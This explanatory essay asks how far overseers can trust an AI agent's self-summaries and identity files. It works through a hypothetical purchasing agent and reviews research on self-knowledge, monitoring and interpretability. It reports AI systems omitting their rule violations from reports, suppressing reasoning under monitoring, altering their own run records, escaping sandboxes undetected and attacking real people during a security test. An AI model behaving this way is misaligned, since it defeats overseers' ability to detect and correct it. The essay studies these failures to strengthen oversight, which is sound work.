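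Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In an earlier pilot, DeepSeek-V3 described one answer as "unhelpful and repetitive". When it was told that it had chosen this answer, it praised the answer for directly addressing the user's request.

Most models did far better than people, but their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated the test with the reasons removed, leaving only a label such as "B" from the first turn. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the swaps, up from 1.5%. Three other models became significantly worse, one became better, and six still caught nearly every swap.

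DeepSeek-R1 accepted about half the false statements even though the label in front of it contradicted them. It had evidently been relying on its written reasons to recognise the choice as its own. Some of the acceptance may have been compliance rather than a failure to notice the error. When Wu's experimenter reported the choice correctly but argued for the other answer, the typical model yielded in 91.4% of cases. Models were also more likely to accept a swap when their original preference was weak.

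An agent that has only its notes is worse off than any of these models. Suppose the supplier agent chose a firm for its price, but a faulty summary recorded that it chose the firm for its safety record. The original reasoning is gone and the false entry has replaced the label, so even the six models that needed only a label would have nothing to compare the entry with. But this is an inference from short conversations. Wu's models, all from 2024 and 2025, judged chatbot answers over two turns, and nobody has tried the experiment on an agent that has been working for months.

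### Attachment to an answer shown as one's own

Models also give extra weight to an answer when it is presented as their own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, usually with advice that supposedly came from another model. The software sometimes left the first answer visible and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

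Across 2,000 questions, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When advice contradicted the first answer, these rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, though the answer contained no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same tendency.

The effect largely disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when it saw no answer (31.3%). An agent might therefore be less likely to revise "I chose the cheaper firm because its record was acceptable" than the same sentence about another agent. Identity files and memory notes are mostly in the first person, so agents may give the old judgements in them more weight than the evidence justifies.

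Gemma did not always keep an answer displayed as its own, however. In a further test, the model was asked which of two numbers was even, and the software displayed a wrong answer as the model's own. Gemma corrected it 74.5% of the time. When the software displayed its real, correct answer, Gemma switched in only 8.8% of cases. So a model can often reject a false record of its own answer if it can easily work out the truth. The supplier agent could do this for a delivery date, which it can look up, but not for a claim that it puts safety first, which it can't.

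### When the description changes the behaviour

An identity file also acts as an instruction, so it can change the agent it describes. A pilot in *Layered Mutability* tested this with GPT-4.1-mini. The original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and an edited version called for short, confident ones with few caveats. The agent then gave advice on five workplace problems, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice, and another model scored how closely each answer matched the decisive style.

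| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Match with the active self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Built up under the edited version | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Built up under the edited version | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Editing the description was enough to change the behaviour, from 2.0 to 7.0. Restoring the original did not undo the change once the agent had gathered memories. The share of the shift that remained was:

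(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the new style survived, and the agent's behaviour matched its file much less closely than before. An overseer reading the restored file would have found a description of a careful agent.

The pilot can't show that the edited description affected the agent through its memories. While the agent was forming those memories, simulated users kept rewarding speed and confidence, and the agent could store these preferences. An agent that had kept the careful description throughout might also have become more decisive after reading its memories, but the pilot didn't include one for comparison.

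A second pilot collected 240 answers from two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten tasks and compared them with the answers of an unedited agent without memories. After the original description was restored, the difference in meaning was still almost 80% of what it had been under the edited one. But the agent had not written the memories, which were 50 fixed questions and answers about software, so they could not have carried over anything from the period under the edited description. As the paper acknowledges, any change to the context might make the answers differ, so this pilot adds little to the first.

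A self-description can also push an agent away from what it describes. When Mahajan and colleagues prompted models with each model's own ranking of values, this happened to many of them. So the supplier agent's manager can't assume that loading "I put safety first" every morning will make the agent safer.

### When agents rewrite their own values

Over time, the agent may revise the sentence itself. Ng and colleagues recorded this in their MicroVerse simulation, where agents competing for water could edit a copy of their profile. Their main pilot had nine runs, each with the same 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5.

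The agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The largest group, with 27, concerned self-deception. One ruthless character added, "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." Another, a trader, revised its profile five times without completing a trade and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception".

The apparently hard-won self-knowledge in these lines may come from the prompt, since telling each agent to decide whether it had changed invites a story about moral growth. Training for helpful and harmless behaviour may encourage the same language. The researchers found the self-deception theme by reading through the results afterwards, and nobody tested whether agents that renounced self-deception then acted differently.

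A longer list of boundaries did not mean a stricter agent, either. In one run, the ruthless characters gained nine boundaries in total, but the gain fell to one when the researchers removed close paraphrases and counted only rules that protect others. A manager who sees the supplier agent's list of principles growing should check what the new ones rule out.

Most agents never revised their profiles. In a second pilot of three short runs, Ng and colleagues varied how much important memory an agent had to accumulate before the software prompted it to reflect. Five of the 25 agents changed their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. An unchanged identity file may therefore mean only that the software seldom prompts the agent to reconsider it. Agents that died early also had no chance to revise their profiles, so the revised profiles come mostly from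 survivors.

### Three causes of a mismatch

Suppose the manager finds in September that the supplier agent's sentence doesn't fit its record of purchases. The agent may have been wrong about itself in March. It may have been right then but changed since, because of new memories or a newer underlying model. Or the sentence may have changed the agent, so that the sentence fits the purchases since March but not the earlier ones.

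If the company has kept the old model and files, the manager can try to tell these apart by giving the agent the same pairs of bids in three conditions. In each pair, one firm is safer and the other is cheaper. The invented percentages below show how often the agent picks the safer firm.

| Cause | March, before the agent wrote the sentence | September, sentence removed | September, sentence present |
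|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence was wrong when written | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The agent has changed since | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| The sentence has changed the agent | 30% | 30% | 80% |

In the last row, the sentence is now true, but only while it stays in the file. If a manager deleted it as redundant because the agent was clearly careful about safety, the agent would go back to behaving as it did in March. If the sentence had instead made the agent less careful about safety, as happened to some of Mahajan and colleagues' models, the three figures might be 80%, 80% and 30%.

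Real results are unlikely to be this tidy, because more than one cause can operate at once. The first *Layered Mutability* pilot suggests that notes written under the influence of the sentence may keep the agent's behaviour in place after the sentence is gone. If the agent has spent six months writing such notes, the three figures might be 30%, 65% and 80%. The rise from 30% to 65% would then appear unrelated to the sentence, even if the sentence had started it.

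Removing the notes as well would show whether they maintain the behaviour, but not why the agent wrote them. To find out why, the manager would need a second agent that had done the same six months of work without ever reading the sentence.

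## What overseers can and cannot use self-summaries for

The supplier agent's manager may never run those comparisons, but still has to decide what to do with the statement "I put safety first". How much proof it needs depends on how the manager uses it. If the manager only uses it as an idea for a test, a false statement wastes an afternoon of work, but if the manager stops reviewing large orders because of it, the company may end up with unsafe parts.

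### Ranking the uses

This table runs from the safest use to the most dangerous.

| Use | What has to be true | What a mistake costs | Advisable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a promise to check against the logs | The promise is specific enough to break | Little, because the logs expose a broken promise | Yes |
| Spotting a misunderstood instruction | The text shows how the agent has recorded the instruction | A short correction, or a misunderstanding that stays hidden | Yes |
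| Finding hypotheses to test | Some of its claims are worth testing | A wasted test | Yes |
| Investigating after an admission | Agents with the problem admit it more often than agents without it | A wasted investigation | Yes, if false admissions are rare |
| Noticing a change between versions | The text changes when behaviour changes | A false alarm, or a missed change | Only as an extra alarm |
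| Treating silence as evidence of no violation | The agent notices and reports nearly every violation | Violations continue | No |
| Reducing monitoring | The summary is accurate and complete, and stays so when fewer people are checking | Harm continues and nobody sees it | No |
| Approving release or wider authority | The same, and it holds in situations the agent has not met | Harm on a larger scale | No |

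Promises are the first thing overseers can use in a self-summary, because a promise doesn't have to describe the agent correctly to be useful. A program can check every order against "I will not buy from a firm with an open safety violation." It can't check orders against "I will buy responsibly," because no order clearly breaks that promise.

Overseers can check a self-summary for misunderstood instructions because the stored text helps steer the agent. Suppose the company banned firms with any open violation, but the identity file reads "avoid firms with several open violations". The manager has found an error that could lead to a bad order, even if the agent knows little about itself. A correct restatement is weaker evidence that the agent will follow the rule, since the agents in Unfinished-Bench usually wrote out a rule in their reasoning before they broke it.

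A summary can also suggest tests that the manager would not have thought of. If the agent writes "I check accident records less carefully when a delivery is urgent", comparing its checks on urgent and routine orders is worthwhile even if the sentence turns out to be false.

Comparing summaries from different versions of an agent takes more care. If the company moves the agent to a newer model and labour standards disappear from its summary, the manager has a reason to test how the new version treats labour standards. But a model words its answer differently each time, so the manager should first collect several summaries from each version to see how much they vary. The manager should still run the tests if the summary hasn't changed, because the agent's behaviour can change without the summary reflecting it.

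A summary that reports no violations is weak evidence that none occurred. An agent can't report a violation that it didn't notice or that compaction removed from its history, and agents often leave out violations they did notice. Overseers who reduce monitoring also lose the evidence that would show the summary to be false.

Overseers have the most reason not to approve an agent on its word when the stakes are high. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An overseer who had only asked that question would not have learned that the model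 was likely to attack. Models from other companies gave similar results.

### What reassurance and admissions are worth

Suppose a company runs 1,000 purchasing agents, and 5% of them have a harmful tendency, such as splitting orders to stay under the approval limit. Each agent writes a summary that either reassures the reader or admits the tendency. Reassuring summaries come from 98% of the sound agents and 90% of the harmful ones. These invented rates would produce the following numbers:

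| Summary | Harmful agents | Sound agents | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 45 | 931 | 4.6% |
| Admission | 5 | 19 | 21% |

The shares come from Bayes' rule, which weighs how common each kind of agent is by how often it writes that kind of summary:

P(harmful, given reassurance) = (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.046

P(harmful, given admission) = (0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.21

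An admission raises the probability from 5% to roughly 20%, but reassurance only lowers it to 4.6%. The manager learns little from reassurance because nearly every agent offers it.

Suppose an investigation costs $5,000 and would prevent a $50,000 loss if the agent is harmful. Investigating is then worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 10%. The manager would not investigate without a summary or after a reassuring one, but would after an admission. Reassurance would change the decision only if this threshold were between 4.6% and 5%.

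An admission is still far from proof, since 19 of the 24 agents that make one are sound. If the company shut down every agent that admitted the tendency, about four in five of those it shut down would be harmless. False admissions do happen: one control model with no planted misbehaviour confessed to harmful-sounding goals when asked directly. The value of an admission depends heavily on how common they are:

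| Sound agents that falsely admit the tendency | Probability of harm after an admission | Probability of harm after reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 72% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 21% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, sound agents admit the tendency as often as harmful ones, so neither an admission nor a denial helps distinguish them. Training agents to confess more readily could therefore make admissions less useful, unless it also teaches them not to confess to things they haven't done. Specific admissions are less affected because overseers can check them. If an agent writes "I split the order of 3 June into two parts", the manager can look up the order in a few minutes.

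A reassuring self-summary would be stronger evidence of safety if harmful agents were more candid. In Unfinished-Bench, agents that had broken a rule disclosed it in 38% of their final reports. If harmful purchasing agents admitted their tendency at the same rate and false admissions stayed at 2%, a reassuring summary would lower the probability of harm to 3.2%. To lower it to 1%, about 81% of harmful agents would have to admit their tendency.

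Asking repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. If the answers were independent, ten reassuring summaries in a row would lower the probability to about 2.2%. But the same model writes all ten from the same training and notes, so anything that made the first one wrong would probably affect the rest.

### A checking procedure for the supplier agent

The manager can get more from the summary by making it predict something. The procedure has six steps.

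1. **Keep the raw logs.** The software should save every bid the agent received, every tool call, the reasoning traces and each version of the agent's files, in a place the agent can't edit. Traces are worth the storage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that access to a model's reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%.
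2. **Write predictions before seeing outcomes.** "I put safety first" becomes "between these two bids, I will choose the second". The agent makes its predictions in one session and its choices in another, and the software saves none of the predictions to memory. Otherwise the agent could read them and act to match.
3. **Use altered cases.** The manager takes real past orders and changes one thing at a time, such as the safety record, the deadline or the order in which the bids appear. Most cases should set safety against price, because an agent with any priorities at all will pick a bid that is both safer and cheaper.
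4. **Get rival forecasts.** The manager puts the same cases to the agent as questions about capable AI agents in general, then asks another model to forecast this agent's choices from its purchase log.
5. **Date each claim.** Each sentence in the summary should carry the date, the model version and the version of the files the agent was using. A new model or a large change in its memory means that the manager has to repeat the tests.
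6. **Keep the summary out of the reward.** Nobody should train the agent on how good its summary looks. The manager should also keep the results of investigations out of its notes, because an agent that reads "mentioning split orders led to a review" could stop mentioning them without any training.

Here is how the results might look for 200 altered pairs of bids, again with invented numbers:

| Source of the forecast | Correct out of 200 |
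|---|---|
| The agent, about itself | 156 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 152 |
| Another model, from the purchase log | 168 |

The agent predicted 78% of its own choices, compared with 76% for the generic question. Suppose the two forecasts disagreed on 40 pairs, and the agent's was right on 22 and the generic one on 18. Forty tosses of a fair coin give 22 or more heads about a third of the time, so this result doesn't show that the agent knows anything particular about itself. The manager would do better to rely on the other model's forecast.

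The manager also has to avoid choosing the most flattering comparison after seeing the results. Blandfort and Pawar guarded against this by choosing their question wording and main claims on one part of the data, then scoring everything once on a part they had set aside. The manager could try several phrasings on 50 pairs of bids and use the best one on the other 200.

Rare behaviour needs a different approach because tests can easily miss it. If the agent splits no orders in 200 tests, it could still do so in up to about 1.5% of cases, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At 5,000 orders a year, that would be up to about 75 split orders. A program that searches every real order for suspicious pairs would find them with less effort than further tests, and without relying on the agent's account.

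### Whether memory reveals an agent's values

An agent's memory may seem to be better evidence of its values than its answers to questions. Each time the agent saves one fact and discards another, it makes a small choice about what matters. Its notes could also be harder to fake than its answers, because false notes would interfere with its work, while a false answer to an overseer may have no consequences for it.

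The second argument in favour is practical. When an agent learns on the job by writing text, a monitor can compare today's files with yesterday's, alert the manager to a new sentence about goals, and restore the old version. If the agent learned by changing its own parameters, nobody could open a file and read what had changed. Monitoring the files is especially useful when several agents share a memory, because a changed priority could spread from one to the others.

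False notes can harm an agent, as they did for Cloos and colleagues' island agents, but an agent that is wrong about a physical object can discover its mistake by trying something. It has no similar way to check a note like "I value honesty". The supplier agent can buy parts successfully for a year with a wrong account of its own priorities, so the failures that expose errors in its other notes rarely expose errors in its self-summary.

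What an agent keeps also depends on the summarising prompt, the word limit and the process that promotes old notes, so it is only partly the agent's choice. If the supplier agent's memory contains 140 notes on prices and three on accident records, the reason may be that the software prompts it to record prices. To test this, the manager could give the agent sessions that contain both kinds of information, change the instructions for saving notes, and see whether the imbalance remains.

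Blandfort and Pawar found that an outside model made better use of a model's record than the model itself did, which is the most direct evidence against self-testimony. The agent's notes could still be useful evidence if they contain something about its values that the raw logs lack. To test this, the manager could have one model forecast new orders from the logs alone, a second from the logs and the agent's ordinary notes, and a third from all of these and the self-summary. If the second forecast is more accurate than the first, what the agent chooses to remember is informative. The self-summary adds something only if the third forecast is more accurate than the second. On present evidence, the manager should expect the ordinary notes to help more than the self-summary.

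### What an outside review can settle

The manager might hope to skip this work because the model's developer has already assessed the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument's eight main claims cover topics such as covert capabilities, known and unknown misalignment, and safeguards. The report puts Claude's own review of the assessment in a separate section.

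METR's reviewers examined this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

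Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a written argument, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions unchanged.

For the supplier agent, why METR agreed matters more than the fact that it agreed. A model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe may still describe its own priorities wrongly, and splitting an order in two takes little ability. The manager therefore can't apply the "low risk" finding in the developer's report to the agent's identity file. A page written by the agent also can't confidently rule out misalignment if a long report backed by test results can't.

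In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it noted some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. It also gave weight to the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. The supplier agent's likely faults are similarly minor, and many concern rules that exist only in one company, so the manager is more likely to find them in that company's purchase log than in any developer's assessment.

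METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

### Agents that suspect a test

Newer models very often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. The manager's altered bids could also make an agent suspect a test. An agent that recognises the bids as artificial might choose the safer firm every time, in line with its summary, but go back to buying on price in real orders. The summary would then pass the check even though it didn't describe how the agent makes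 its real purchases.

But an agent can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, and Opus 5 did so in 32%. As cheema points out, these figures don't measure how much a model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

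The manager can measure how much a test label changes the agent's choices by showing it the same 100 pairs of bids in two separate sessions, once as live orders and once under a heading that calls them an evaluation. If the agent picks the safer firm 90 times with the heading and 60 times without it, the heading raised the rate by 30 percentage points. Even the 60 percent may overstate how often the agent picks the safer firm in real work if the unlabelled bids look artificial, so the manager should also compare it with the agent's choices in real past orders where a safer firm competed with a cheaper one.

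An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is also a poor reason to discount its bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the supplier agent splits an order and its trace reads "these bids are probably fake", the manager should still count the split as evidence.

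Other findings from the institute suggest that the logs may become less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One of these properties is the agent's need to reason in writing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could do this only with problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could weigh two bids without leaving its reasons in the trace.

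Overseers who rely on logs of actions can also miss misbehavior. In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

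These results come from tests in which researchers told the models what to attempt, so they show what an agent could hide but not how often agents hide things. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. Split orders should be fairly easy to catch, because both halves have to appear in the company's accounts.

According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching, so a short trace may be a reaction to the monitoring. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs, which is a good reason for the manager to store the supplier agent's logs where that agent can't reach them.

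### Reading internal activity

If agents put less of their reasoning into words, overseers may have to look inside the model. In December, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gave this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, had turned towards tools for present-day safety work. Some of these tools translate activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, into sentences a person can read.

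*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It starts with two copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, which favours descriptions that carry a lot of information about them.

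This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a description could help the second copy rebuild the numbers and still contain a false detail. Still, the descriptions became more informative during training, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. The researchers confirmed their case studies by other methods. Anthropic also used the tool on a model that had cheated on a training task and found that the model had been thinking about how to avoid detection.

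Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. The monitors' output is also written by a language model, so overseers need to check it against behaviour, as they do with a self-summary.

The tool could be most helpful while the agent is writing its self-summary. Suppose the agent writes "I put safety first" while the translated activations mention the manager's upcoming decision on the agent's spending limit. That would suggest that the agent is adjusting its account to its reader, which is hard to distinguish from confabulation by reading the summary alone. If the translation shows no such thought, the manager has learned little, because the tool may have missed it.

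The tool is less suited to checking whether a statement like "I put safety first" is true. The statement covers six months of orders, and the activations behind it may contain no record of how the agent handled them. Attribution similarity, which compares the parts of a network used to make choices with the parts used to report them, addresses that question more directly but can't yet certify an individual agent.

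The method also requires access to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions for several open models, so a company that runs one of those models could try the method itself. If the supplier agent uses a closed model, only the developer can read its activations, so the manager would have to ask the developer to apply the method. The manager would still need the purchase log to find out which suppliers the agent chose.
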